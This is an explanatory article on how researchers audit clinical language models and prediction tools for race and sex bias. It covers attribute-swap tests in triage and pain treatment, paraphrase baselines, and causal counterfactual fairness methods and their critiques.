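In 2025, Omar and colleagues published one of the largest swap audits. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, and collected over 1.7 million outputs. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the audit covered triage, testing, treatment and mental-health assessment, and found differences by race, housing, income and LGBTQIA+ identity that had no medical justification.

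Many of these differences were toward more care. The models sent patients described as Black or homeless to urgent care more often than the same patients without the description. A high flip rate therefore doesn't by itself mean that the models were denying care to these groups. The extra referrals weren't necessarily a benefit either, because a patient who doesn't need urgent care gains little from it and may get invasive tests as a result.

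The 1.7 million outputs make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they come from only 1,000 cases. Nine models and 32 versions of each case give 288,000 combinations, with about six outputs for each. More outputs per case help to estimate more precisely how a model responds to that case, but they don't make the sample of cases more varied.

Aljohani and colleagues ran their own audit on ten open models, which a hospital can download and run on its own computers. They used 352 real visits by children to an emergency department, plus 245 vignettes in the style of a triage handbook. The models had to assign each child a level on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a triage scale from 1, the most urgent, to 5, the least. The researchers then added one line to the record, for instance that the patient was uninsured or needed an interpreter, and compared the new level with the old:

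$$\Delta \mathrm{ESI} = \mathrm{ESI}_{\text{with the line}} - \mathrm{ESI}_{\text{without it}}$$

A positive difference means that the added line made the case less urgent, which the researchers call an undertriage shift. A negative difference means that the line made the case more urgent, which they call an overtriage shift. They report the two separately because undertriage can make a sick child wait too long, while overtriage can give a healthy child a bed that somebody else needs.

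The researchers instructed the models to ignore insurance, language, race and other non-clinical context, but the levels still changed. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, the flip rate was 16.02 percent. After the researchers trained it further on triage cases, the rate fell to 5.27 percent, the lowest of the ten models. Neither larger models nor models built for medicine were reliably steadier. When either version of Qwen changed a level, the average shift was barely above one level, so large jumps were rare. Some of the larger and medical models produced more large jumps.

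An auditor can also change race and sex together, since a system may treat Black women differently from both Black men and white women. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested language models for such biases in emergency triage and found that the models favored some combinations of race and sex over others.

### An audit of pain treatment that measured its own noise

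Pain suits a swap test because no scan or blood test measures it, so a doctor has to interpret what the patient says and does. Human doctors have a poor record of treating pain equally. Young and Matthews cite a study of an emergency department in which women and men had similar pain scores, but 45 percent of the women and 56 percent of the men received an opioid. An early test of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, on a set of cases called Q-Pain, also found that they treated patients differently for some combinations of race and gender.

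In November 2026 Young and Matthews tested 17 newer models in 24 configurations, since several models ran under more than one setting. All the configurations received six vignettes of acute pain, and the 17 configurations that could run the 50 Q-Pain cases in reasonable time received those too. Each patient appeared as a man and as a woman of each of four races. Some versions stated race and sex, while others suggested them only through a name, though pronouns in the Q-Pain cases also revealed the sex. The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided about opioids.

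Young and Matthews' first attempt shows how easily a swap test can miss a bias. The vignettes included the patient's own pain rating, and the four models in this pilot copied it in 61 to 100 percent of their responses. Since the copied number was the same for every patient, no disparity could appear. They then removed the rating and described how the patient behaved instead.

The main study included 1,386 comparisons with a white male patient, and none remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The largest difference in rated pain on the Q-Pain cases was 0.17 points. Six differences remained significant under a more lenient correction applied within each model. In all six, the model rated a Black patient's pain higher or offered that patient an opioid more often. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with its reasoning mode on offered opioids to Black patients about 10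 percentage points more often than to white men.

They also compared the swaps with a noise floor. When the name changed but the seed stayed the same, the model Ministral 3 changed its decision about strong opioids in 8.6 percent of pairs, compared with a noise floor of 16.0 percent. The lower rate doesn't show that names mattered less than chance, because the runs behind the noise floor had different seeds, which makes disagreement more likely. When the name comparison also used different seeds, the decision changed in 18.9 percent of pairs, close to the floor. Across all the configurations in the larger study, changing the patient's identity typically added only half a percentage point to the floor, and never more than 4.2 points.

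The result for pain ratings is quite strong, because Young and Matthews could rule out any difference as large as one point on the scale. The result for opioids is weaker, because a difference of about 20 percentage points remained possible in the first four models, which were tested on only the six vignettes. Six cases are too few to give a significant result after correction for seven comparisons, since all six would point the same way by chance in 2 of 64 trials.

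A hospital can draw only limited conclusions from this audit and would have to test the model it plans to use, with the same settings. Responses varied far more between models than between patients. On the Q-Pain cases, one model recommended the high opioid dose for the white man in 6 percent of responses and another did so in 93 percent. Also, the models from the large American companies, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were not those companies' most capable.

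### Checking the change against what happened to the patient

A swap alone doesn't show whether a higher pain rating or a more urgent triage level is right. To check, Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas used records from emergency departments in California and Massachusetts to pair patients who had looked about equally ill (UT Southwestern, *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases*, 2026). Only one patient in each pair later got worse (Alexander, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, 2026). The researchers asked three open language models which patient should be seen first. Given only clinical information, all three did much better than chance at picking the patient who later got worse.

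The researchers then added a detail to that patient's summary and checked whether the model switched to the other patient. They ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. A history of frequent emergency visits made the models switch in up to 9.4 percent of comparisons, and a psychiatric history in up to 9.5 percent. Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm.

Some of those switches would have happened anyway, because the models' answers are unstable and a model that has already picked the right patient can only switch to the wrong one. The difference between the effects of the various details is therefore better evidence than the 9.5 percent. If any extra text could confuse the models, adding a patient's race should have done about as much harm as adding a psychiatric history.

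Jarrett and colleagues also compared neutral with stigmatizing wording, and the stigmatizing version did more harm every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. However, the paired wordings don't always carry the same information. A doctor would read one pair, "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", as two different conditions. Still, a patient who injected heroin that day should, if anything, be seen sooner, so a lower priority is hard to defend on medical grounds.

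Unlike a simple swap test, this design needs an outcome, which is a disadvantage because outcomes can mislead. For example, some patients may have avoided getting worse because staff treated them quickly. The models also compared only two patients at a time, whereas a triage nurse has to rank a whole waiting room. Even so, this design gives better evidence of harm than a flip rate because it connects the changed answer to a patient who needed help.

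### Every edit also changes the words

All of these audits have to change the text to change a patient's sex. Yang and colleagues argue that this undermines the usual inference that a system is biased if its answer changes. A language model may react to the new words regardless of their meaning.

In their test on the 919 MedQA questions, swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9 percent of the answers from a small model based on DeepSeek-R1. They then had another language model paraphrase one sentence in each question, altering about as much text as the gender swap had. The paraphrases changed 14.1 percent of the answers, a difference well within chance. An auditor who saw only the gender-swap result would have reported that gender affects about one diagnosis in seven.

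In a larger model, by contrast, swapping the gender changed 7.4 percent of answers and paraphrasing changed 6.0 percent, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance (p = 0.038). This model's answers were more stable overall, which made the small effect of gender easier to detect.

The argument draws on an idea from epidemiology. Researchers can measure "the effect of exercise" only if every kind of exercise has the same effect, or if they specify which kind they mean. Similarly, a record can indicate that a patient is a woman by using "female", "she" or a name. If a model responds differently to each, there is no single effect of sex to measure, and the auditor has measured the effect of one particular edit.

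Yang and colleagues then reanalyzed MedPerturb, a set of 100 clinical vignettes with questions about whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed resources such as lab tests. An earlier analysis had concluded that changes to gender and writing style influenced language models more than they influenced human experts. Yang and colleagues compared each kind of edit with a paraphrase of matching size, for two models and five measures of change. Only 5 of the 120 tests were significant. All five concerned the smaller model's response to "colorful" language, with exclamations and words like "really", and none concerned gender.

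This is weaker evidence that the models ignore gender than it may seem. A hundred vignettes are too few to reveal a small effect. On one question the smaller model said yes in 99 of the 100 cases, so the flip rate could barely vary. A paraphrase can also accidentally change the medical meaning, for instance by making a symptom sound milder, which raises the baseline flip rate that a real effect has to exceed. Yang and colleagues make this last point, and they say a null result means only that the effect of the swap couldn't be distinguished from the effect of rewording.

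Their criticism applies to several other audits. Aljohani and colleagues had their models always choose the most probable answer, which removes most random variation but not sensitivity to wording. They also compared a record with an extra line to a record without one, so part of the 16 percent could come from adding any line at all. Their data allow a better comparison, between a line saying the patient has commercial insurance and one saying the patient has none.

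Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, put a sentence stating age, race and sex in front of 150 exam questions and found that 20.3 percent of the six models' answers changed. When a question's opening gave no age, their program filled in 45, even for a case about a newborn. Another question was about the statistics of a published study and had no patient in it, but the added sentence still introduced a "45-year-old Black male". To their credit, they call the method "a stress test rather than a clean causal intervention".

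### A fairer comparison

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose comparing every swap with a harmless edit of the same size, because bigger edits change more of a model's answers. About 6 percent of the answers on managing at home changed when paraphrases altered 5 percent of the text, and 14 percent changed when they altered 60 percent. A one-word gender swap would therefore look harmless if it were compared with a paraphrase that rewrote half the note.

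The attribute-swap test needs a stronger baseline than a rerun of the same text. In the MedPerturb data, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model changed the answers more than a rerun did, but 12 of those 14 no longer stood out when compared with a matched paraphrase. An audit that uses reruns as its baseline, as the pain audit did, can therefore overstate bias, which only strengthens the pain audit's null result.

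The next step is to look at the model's probabilities instead of its final answers. If a swap lowers the probability of "urgent" from 95 to 85 percent, the decision stays the same and the flip rate records nothing. For each case, Yang and colleagues calculate how far the swap moves the probabilities and subtract how far the paraphrase moves them:

$$\Delta_i = d(x_i, x_i^{\text{swap}}) - d(x_i, x_i^{\text{paraphrase}})$$

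Here $x_i$ is the original text and $d$ is the distance between the model's probabilities for two versions of it. If the average of $\Delta_i$ is clearly above zero, the swap shifts the model's probabilities more than rewording does. In simulations, this comparison detected moderate effects that the flip rate nearly always missed.

To show that the method isn't simply too strict, the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked the model whether the patient was male. The answer flipped in 87 percent of cases with the smaller model and 96 percent with the larger one, far above the floor. Adding one year to the patient's age, which shouldn't affect the answer, had almost no effect. The main practical drawback is that auditors can't see the probabilities inside some commercial models, including Claude, so they have to rely on those models' answers.

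### Why the direction of the changes matters more

Random instability can greatly raise the flip rate, but it doesn't systematically favour men or women. If the stated sex makes no difference to the hospital's model, then when the two versions of a note get different decisions, the woman's version is as likely to be the urgent one as the man's. The 80 changed decisions should therefore split roughly 40 to 40. A split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would occur by chance only about 3 percent of the time.

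Noise makes a one-sided effect look milder when it is measured as a ratio. If 60 of the 80 changes are noise and split evenly, 30 each way, then the remaining 20 all went against women. The ratio of 50 to 30, about 1.7, doesn't show this, and it would be even closer to 1 for a noisier model with the same bias. Noise doesn't shrink the difference between the two counts, which is 20 per 1,000 patients. Audits should publish both counts so that readers can calculate the difference.

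When the model's probabilities are available, the auditor can estimate direction with a regression:

$$y_i^{\text{swap}} - y_i^{\text{paraphrase}} = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The outcome $y$ is the model's log-odds for one of two answers over the other. The variable $d_i$ is $+1$ if the edit changed a man to a woman and $-1$ if it changed a woman to a man, and $\varepsilon_i$ is all other variation. If editing shifts the answers the same way regardless of the swap's direction, that shift cancels out when there are equal numbers of swaps in each direction. Only an effect that reverses with the swap contributes to $\beta$.

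Yang and colleagues tried this on short biographies of professors and nurses, where they expected to find bias. They asked two language models for each person's profession. In the larger model, changing a man into a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which cuts the odds by almost 40 percent, and the effect was far too consistent to be chance. But the flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than for paraphrases, because the model was usually too sure of its answer for a shift of that size to change it. In a hospital, a similar shift would change the model's answer only for borderline patients, who may be the ones for whom staff most want a second opinion.

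So a high flip rate can be mostly noise, and a real bias can exist even when the rate is low. The direction of the flips helps with both problems, but an auditor can use it only if one answer is better for the patient than the other. The better answer is usually clear in triage but less clear for opioids, where a higher dose may relieve pain or do harm. Direction doesn't apply to an exam question in which the model changes its diagnosis from one disease to another.

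A consistent shift in one direction also shows only that something in the edit affects the output, not that race or sex is the cause. Especially when the edit changes a name, the cause could be a detail the auditor didn't mean to test.

### What a name adds and what an edit leaves behind

Auditors can use names to signal race and sex. Real notes often contain names, and a model may respond more cautiously when the text says "Black" outright. But a name also suggests the patient's age, social class and region. "Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?", a study that used names to signal race on résumés, had the same problem.

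Young and Matthews used two names for each group in their six vignettes. Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate the other groups' pain slightly higher than white men's, but almost all of the difference came from one of the two white men, Greg Baker, whose pain it rated lower than any other patient's. The other groups scored 0.13 points higher than him on average, but only 0.01 points higher than the second white man, Todd Walsh. The differences are tiny and the researchers did not test them formally, but an audit with Greg Baker as its only white man could have reported that the model rates white men's pain lower, based on a single name. Young and Matthews also cite an analysis of 14.8 million prompts, in which different ways of signalling the same group led to different conclusions about the size of a bias and even its direction.

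An edit can also change too little of the record. After the auditor changes F to M, the notes may still list a contraceptive pill or a visit to a gynaecologist. Such details are proxies, which carry information about a protected attribute without naming it. A model that uses them may still treat the patient as a woman, and the swap will seem to have no effect.

Proxies can also hide a disparity completely. The care-management program that underestimated Black patients' needs would have had a flip rate of zero for race, because race was not among its inputs. Jarrett and colleagues' finding about frequent emergency visits raises a similar concern. If one group relies on emergency departments more because it has less access to other doctors, a model that gives frequent visitors lower priority will disadvantage that group even if race is not an input.

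Auditors can change the proxies themselves. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) describes an audit that used 32 proxies, each with a positive and a negative wording. The researchers found that language models discriminated between patients based on these proxies. It can be hard to tell whether such a difference is unfair, because many proxies also bear on how ill the patient might be.

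### A vignette is not a consultation

In most of these tests, the model reads a short, tidy case once and gives a brief answer. Young and Matthews allowed one sentence of explanation, and they present their null result as specific to this task. It may not hold for longer notes, dialect or free-text reasoning. In a real consultation, the system might ask follow-up questions, and it could ask a man about his heart and a woman about her stress. A clinician would also see the advice and might ignore it, perhaps more often for some patients than for others. A test with one prompt and one answer can't detect differences in follow-up questions or in how clinicians use the advice.

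The auditor also writes the same symptoms into both versions, but in practice one person reports the symptoms and another writes them down. According to epocrates, playing down the symptoms in the ChatGPT Health test made the tool far more likely to recommend less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7). If nurses tend to write "mild discomfort" for a woman where they would write "chest pain" for a man, a model that treats identical notes identically would still send more of the women home. A swap test can't detect this because it changes the patient's sex without changing the nurse's wording.

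## Causal counterfactual fairness, which asks how the whole record would differ

Counterfactual fairness, unlike an attribute swap, accounts for differences in how nurses describe women and men, because it compares a woman's real record with the one she would have had as a man. The auditor has to calculate that second record from a theory of how sex affects everything else in the file.

Auditors write the theory down as a structural causal model, which Kusner and colleagues build from observed variables, background variables and a set of equations. Observed variables are the entries in the record, such as sex, age, a blood marker and the nurse's pain score. Background variables are influences that the record lacks and the model doesn't explain, such as how badly the heart is damaged. Each observed variable has an equation that calculates its value from its direct causes. The equation for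 the pain score, for instance, might combine the patient's actual pain, the patient's sex and the nurse's habits.

The auditor can draw the equations as a diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. When sex changes, any variable that can be reached from sex by following the arrows may change too. All other variables, such as age, stay the same.

Such a model has to support stronger claims than ordinary statistics does. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Causal Fairness Field Guide*, explain the difference using Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". The bottom rung covers associations, such as how often men with a given marker have heart disease, which hospital data can show. The middle rung covers the average effect of an intervention, which a randomized trial can often estimate. The top rung covers counterfactuals, or what would have happened to a particular patient if something had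 been different, given what did happen to her. No trial can observe the same patient under both conditions.

### Three steps to a counterfactual record

Kusner and colleagues call a prediction $\hat{Y}$ counterfactually fair if, for every patient with record $x$ in group $a$, and for every other group $a'$,

$$P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) \quad \text{for every } y$$

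Here $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ is the prediction that the patient would get if the auditor set the group to $a'$ and changed everything in the record that group affects. Both sides of the equation have the same condition after the bar because both are about the same real patient.

The auditor first infers the patient's background from her real record, then replaces her sex with the other value, and finally recomputes everything downstream of sex with the background unchanged. The tool's output on the recomputed record should match its output on the real one.

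Kusner and colleagues reject a simpler rule that would compare the average prediction if everyone were a woman with the average if everyone were a man. They object that a tool could pass while treating half the patients much too harshly and the other half much too kindly.

Here is the whole calculation for one patient. Suppose a blood marker $X$ depends only on sex and on a background level $U$, which reflects the state of the heart:

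$$X = U + 4A, \quad A = 0 \text{ for women}, \; 1 \text{ for men}$$

Tool 1 flags anyone whose marker is 20 or above. Tool 2 flags women from 18 and men from 22. A woman has a marker of 18.

Her background level $U$ must be 18, since the marker equals $U$ in women. Setting her sex to male and recomputing gives a marker of 18 + 4 = 22. An attribute swap would leave the marker at 18.

| | Her real record | After an attribute swap | Counterfactual record |
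|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Female | Male | Male |
| Marker | 18 | 18 | 22 |
| Tool 1 | Not flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Tool 2 | Flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |

Tool 1 passes the attribute-swap test and fails counterfactual fairness. Tool 2 fails the attribute-swap test and passes counterfactual fairness.

The same holds for other patients. Tool 1 doesn't use sex, so swapping only the sex in a record never changes its decision. But it flags women with a background level of 20 or more and men with a level of 16 or more, so every woman with a marker of at least 16 but below 20 would get a different decision as a man. Tool 2 flags both sexes at a background level of 18 or more, so it is counterfactually fair to everyone, but swapping only the sex changes its decision for anyone with a marker of at least 18 but below 22.

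*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, defines counterfactual fairness on the condition that all other attributes "remain constant". An auditor who followed this definition would therefore get both verdicts backwards. Carey and Wu word their definition similarly, but the formula below it is the causal one.

### Why a fair tool may need to know the patient's sex

Tool 2 passes because it uses sex to undo the effect of sex on the marker. Kusner and colleagues make the same point with car insurance. In their example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars and ignores race will overcharge people of that race. If the relationships are linear, an insurer that fits its prices to both race and car colour charges for aggression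 alone.

Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to build a counterfactually fair tool, each needing stronger assumptions than the last. The first is to use only entries that the protected attribute doesn't affect. This works because the recomputing step doesn't change those entries, but Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026) point out in *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data* that race or sex could affect most of a clinical record. The second is to assume that a hidden trait lies behind several entries and estimate it from them. The third is to assume exact equations, like the one for the blood marker, and use them to calculate the background.

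Kusner and colleagues tried the last two on data from 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. The typical error was 0.873 for a model that used everything, including race and sex, and 0.894 for one that left those two out. The counterfactually fair models had errors of 0.929 with a hidden trait called "knowledge" and 0.918 with exact equations, about 6 and 5 percent higher than the model that used everything. The researchers also tested the two ordinary models for fairness on data simulated from their own causal model. Both looked unfair by race, but they looked roughly fair by sex because sex had almost no effect on grades or exam scores in the fitted equations.

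### Which routes from sex to the decision are unfair?

Full counterfactual fairness rules out every effect of sex on the prediction, direct or indirect. Sometimes this seems too strict. The usual example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where women were rejected more often than men because they tended to apply to departments that rejected a larger share of their applicants. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, do not consider it unfair for sex to affect admission through choice of department. Kusner and colleagues agree, provided the choice is under the applicant's control. Someone who thinks schools steer girls away from certain subjects might still consider the effect unfair.

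Path-specific fairness lets someone judge which routes from the attribute to the decision are fair. The auditor then changes the attribute only along the unfair routes. Suppose nurses record women's pain one point lower than they would record the same pain in a man, and the hospital considers this route unfair. The auditor adds one point to a woman's pain score and leaves the entries on fair routes as they are.

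Chiappa and Gillam build their prediction method on this kind of correction. Some earlier methods averaged over every entry that the unfair route had touched, which discarded the information those entries held about the individual patient. With a correction, a woman whose recorded pain is high compared with other women's still gets a high score. But the size of the correction can be hard to determine. If something unrecorded, such as anxiety, affects both the pain score and the outcome, standard methods can't work out from the data how much of the effect runs through the pain score.

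The result of the audit can depend on which routes are declared fair. In the blood-marker example, the hospital might reason that the difference in markers is due to biology rather than discrimination, and declare the route through the marker fair. The woman's marker would then stay at 18 in the counterfactual record, and only the direct use of sex would count against a tool. Tool 1 would pass and Tool 2 would fail, as in the attribute-swap test. But if the heart damage follows $U$, Tool 1 is the one that misses sick women, so a shared threshold can be harmful even when the difference in markers is biological and nobody's fault.

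Kashyap and colleagues' pipeline, published in January 2026, shows how researchers now make these choices with real health records. They sort the variables into four groups: the protected attribute, the outcome, the patient's clinical record, and other factors such as demographics and how often the patient sees a doctor. They can then estimate three effects. The direct effect is the change in the outcome when the attribute changes but the clinical record does not, much like an attribute swap averaged over patients. The indirect effect runs through the clinical record. The "spurious" effect comes from the other factors, which may be related to race or sex without being caused by them.

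The researchers predicted four diseases among patients already at risk. For three, they used records from a large urban medical centre with about 5.3 million patients, and for schizophrenia, Medicaid data on 25 million people in 11 American states. They compared the effects in the recorded diagnoses with the effects in the predictions of a model trained without a fairness requirement. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

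| Disease | Attribute | Direct effect, records | Direct effect, model | Indirect effect, records | Indirect effect, model | Effects chosen for reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Sex | 0.3 | 7.3 | 0.8 | 15.3 | Direct and indirect |
| Lupus | Sex | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 | Direct |
| Type 2 diabetes | Race | 1.4 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 5.9 | Direct and indirect |
| Schizophrenia | Race | 1.8 | 12.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 | Direct first, then spurious |

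The direct effects are much larger in the models than in the records, and Kashyap and colleagues conclude that the models made existing bias worse. The increase may be partly an artefact of how they turned each model's scores into yes-or-no predictions, using the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity. When a disease is uncommon, such a threshold flags far more people than will develop it, which allows larger differences between groups.

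The researchers themselves chose which effects to reduce, based on how large each effect was in the records, how much the model enlarged it, and what earlier studies had found. For schizophrenia they gave priority to the direct effect, because doctors are known to overdiagnose the disease in Black patients. They also say that it may be impossible to reduce every effect and keep a model accurate, so they considered accuracy as well as fairness. They add that choosing a model for actual use would take further discussion with clinical experts. Silva (2024), one of Kusner's co-authors, treats such value judgements as an input that people have to supply in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. He says the choice of protected attributes shouldn't be left to an automated procedure either.

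Four boxes are probably too few for the most important judgement, which is whether an indirect effect comes from biology or from doctors' habits. Blood results, diagnoses and prescriptions all share the clinical record box, so the indirect effect combines both. Reducing it in a heart-attack model might remove the influence of biased referrals, or it might remove real signs of disease. The pipeline can't separate the two unless somebody divides the clinical record into smaller boxes.

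Its estimates should also be read with care. In simulations, the researchers found large errors when a record had 500 or more features, so they estimated the effects from a smaller set. For lupus, they report a direct effect of 8.9 points in a model that received neither race nor sex. Such a model can't have a direct effect, because its output can't change unless the rest of the record does. The estimate may reflect information about sex in the discarded features. The direction of the heart-attack result is also unclear, because the researchers interpret a positive indirect effect as meaning that typically male records lead to more diagnoses, but they use the opposite convention for the other three diseases.

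Reducing an effect lowered accuracy much more in some cases than in others. Kashyap and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random patient who develops the disease above a random patient who doesn't. One method removed the direct effect of sex from the heart-attack model and lowered the AUROC only from 0.812 to 0.809, but the indirect effect was still about 11 points. Cutting that to 2.7 points lowered the AUROC to 0.695. For schizophrenia, choosing the model's inputs more carefully removed the direct effect of race with almost no loss of accuracy. No method worked best for every disease, and methods designed for causal fairness sometimes did worse than dropping the inputs that differed most between groups.

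### What if the patient's outcome would differ too?

Medicine poses a problem for counterfactual fairness that car insurance doesn't. If the woman had been male, her record might have been different, and so might whether she had the disease. If she is healthy but would have been ill as a man, a good tool should make different predictions for her and her male counterpart, but counterfactual fairness requires the same prediction for both.

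In 2019 Pfohl and colleagues proposed a version for clinical use, which they called individual equalized counterfactual odds. It compares a patient's prediction with the counterfactual one only where the outcome is the same in both:

$$P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = 1 \mid x, a, Y_{a'} = y) = P(\hat{Y}_{a} = 1 \mid x, a, Y_{a} = y), \quad y = 0, 1$$

Here $Y_{a'}$ is the outcome that the patient would have had in group $a'$. The criterion applies the idea behind equalized odds to a single patient. Pfohl and colleagues justify it by what patients gain. If everyone wants to be flagged, whatever their health, then ordinary counterfactual fairness gives each patient the same benefit in either group. But a healthy patient who gets treatment she doesn't need is worse off, so the benefit depends on the outcome, and the comparison should take the outcome into account.

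They tested the idea on 129,633 adults admitted to hospital at Stanford from 2010 onwards. The models used records available by the end of the first night to predict whether a patient would stay at least seven days or die in hospital. Twenty percent of patients stayed that long, and 2.3 percent died in hospital. A record could contain any of 368,117 items, mostly codes for diagnoses, prescriptions and tests, but not test results or doctors' notes.

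Nobody could write an equation for each of those items by hand, so the researchers trained a variational autoencoder, a two-part neural network. The first part compresses a patient's record into a short list of numbers that stand in for the background variables. The second part rebuilds a record and an outcome from those numbers and a specified group. To create a counterfactual patient, the researchers kept the numbers, changed the group and ran the second part again.

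They then trained the prediction models to be accurate on both real and counterfactual patients, with a penalty whenever two versions of a patient had the same outcome but different predictions. Without the penalty, Black patients' predicted chance of a long stay fell when the researchers recast them as members of any other group, even though the outcome was the same. A modest penalty greatly reduced such differences.

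Training this way barely reduced performance in predicting length of stay. With race as the protected attribute, the AUROC was 0.851 for an ordinary model and between 0.843 and 0.845 for the models trained on counterfactual patients. For predicting death, the AUROC fell from 0.893 to 0.859 with no penalty and to 0.800 with the strongest penalties. The artificial patients alone therefore accounted for a good part of the loss, perhaps because the network had so few real deaths to learn from.

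These results are best read as a demonstration, because the researchers had no real counterfactual patients to check the artificial ones against. They warn that a model they judged fair might be unfair in reality. Some of the comparisons are also hard to interpret because the racial categories included "Unknown", and changing a patient's race to "Unknown" would change the entry on her form without changing her life.

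### Equations that no data can check

The main objection to all of these methods is that the auditor has to assume the structural equations. Kusner and colleagues concede that these equations are "in general unfalsifiable", even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. They advise treating a causal model as a provisional conjecture.

Suppose the blood marker averages 16 in women and 20 in men and follows a bell curve in both, with a standard deviation of 4. The equation $X = U + 4A$ fits these facts, but it also assumes that every woman would have had a marker exactly 4 points higher as a man. The same two bell curves could arise if sex shifted the marker by 2 points in some people and 7 in others, or even changed who has a high marker and who has a low one. Even an experiment that could assign sex at random couldn't distinguish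 these possibilities, since it would show each person's marker under only one sex.

The data do not determine the correlation between a woman's marker and the one she would have had as a man. Silva uses an example like this to show that a tool's fairness can depend on a number that nobody can measure. Under the original equation the correlation is 1, and Tool 2 would be certain to flag the woman with a marker of 18 if she were a man. At a correlation of 0.9, the chance that it would flag her is only about 45 percent. She is an extreme case because her marker is right on the threshold, but the correlation affects other women as well. The next table gives the share of all women whose decision would change if they were men.

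| Assumed correlation | Tool 1 | Tool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 34% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 29% |
| 0 | 50% | 43% |

Tool 2 is counterfactually fair only in the first row, but it is closer to counterfactually fair than Tool 1 in every row. An auditor could defend that comparison without knowing the correlation.

Calculations like this are the usual answer to the objection. Silva recommends more work on bounds, which give the range of results the data allow instead of a single figure. Kusner and colleagues mention methods for making a tool approximately fair under several rival models. A related worry is unmeasured confounding, where a hidden factor affects two of the variables in the model, as poverty might affect both a patient's marker and the diagnoses in her file. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019) describes a way to calculate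 the worst-case change in counterfactual fairness for a given amount of confounding. Even when confounding was high, predictors designed to be counterfactually fair lost less of their fairness than ordinary ones.

This helps, but the auditor still has to say how much confounding, or how low a correlation, is plausible. A physiologist may be able to defend a range for one well-understood blood marker, but it is hard to see who could do so for 368,117 items. Auditors who report that a tool is counterfactually fair should therefore publish, alongside that verdict, their causal model and the range of assumptions under which the verdict holds.

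### Can causal fairness leave everyone worse off?

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) argue in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that requiring causal fairness would usually be a mistake even if the equations were known. They prove that a policy that meets the requirement is almost always "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that there is another feasible policy that every decision-maker prefers. Some patients may well be worse off under that other policy, because the definition is based only on decision-makers' preferences.

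For counterfactual and path-specific fairness, the theorem assumes the following:

- Only a limited share of people can receive the benefit, such as an urgent test.
- The decision-makers agree on who would gain from it at all, and on who would gain more within each group. They may disagree about how much extra weight to give one group.
- Every group contains people who would gain.
- The size of the gain varies smoothly, with no large block of people who would gain exactly the same amount. The gains attached to a person's real and counterfactual records must also vary together smoothly, so that one doesn't fix the other.
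- The fairness rule applies within a finite number of categories of people, and at least two of those categories occur in every group.

The conclusion then holds for "almost every" distribution of people, a technical term that means, roughly, that a distribution picked at random has zero probability of being an exception.

Part of the reason is that the best policies under these assumptions always select the people who would gain most in each group, down to some cut-off, while causal fairness usually requires something else. Nilforoshan and colleagues show this most clearly in a second theorem, about a finite set of possible records, each of which occurs in some patients. If a woman's record gives her the best chance of an urgent test, counterfactual fairness requires her chance to equal the average chance over all the records she might have had as a man. None of those chances can be higher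 than hers, so they must all equal hers. If she might have had any record as a man, every man must get the same chance as she does. Every other woman's chance is also an average over men's records, so it must be the same too.

A hospital would then have to assign tests by lottery. With 2,000 chest-pain patients, 300 of them ill, and 300 urgent tests, it would give each patient a 15 percent chance of being tested and find about 45 of the ill. It could still consider anything that sex doesn't affect, such as age, but not the blood marker. In Nilforoshan and colleagues' simulation of 100,000 college applicants, the best counterfactually fair policy was also to admit everyone with equal probability.

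Tool 2 passes without being a lottery because the marker in the example differs by exactly 4 points between a person's two records. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention this exception, noting that if the effect of the attribute is a constant shift, cut-offs that differ by the same amount are fair. They expect such cases to be rare, since race or sex will usually affect different people differently.

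They are probably right about that, but the theorems concern exact fairness. At a correlation of 0.9, Tool 2 would treat 87 percent of women the same way it would have if they were men, while still picking out the patients of each sex with the highest markers. Exact fairness would mean a lottery, which few people would want just to include the other 13 percent. The theorems are therefore a good reason not to impose causal fairness as an absolute rule, but a much weaker reason not to measure how far a tool departs from it. The assumption that decision-makers agree on who would gain also looks doubtful wherever the labels are biased, as with the program that used spending to measure need.

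Silva raises a related objection, which he considers better motivated than most technical ones. His example is a business owner who applies for a loan and faces prejudice from local customers. A counterfactually fair score leaves out the effect of that prejudice, but the prejudice still makes the business more likely to fail, so the loan may not help its owner. He replies that a prediction isn't yet a decision, and that society could share the cost of failure, for instance through public funds or tax incentives for banks.

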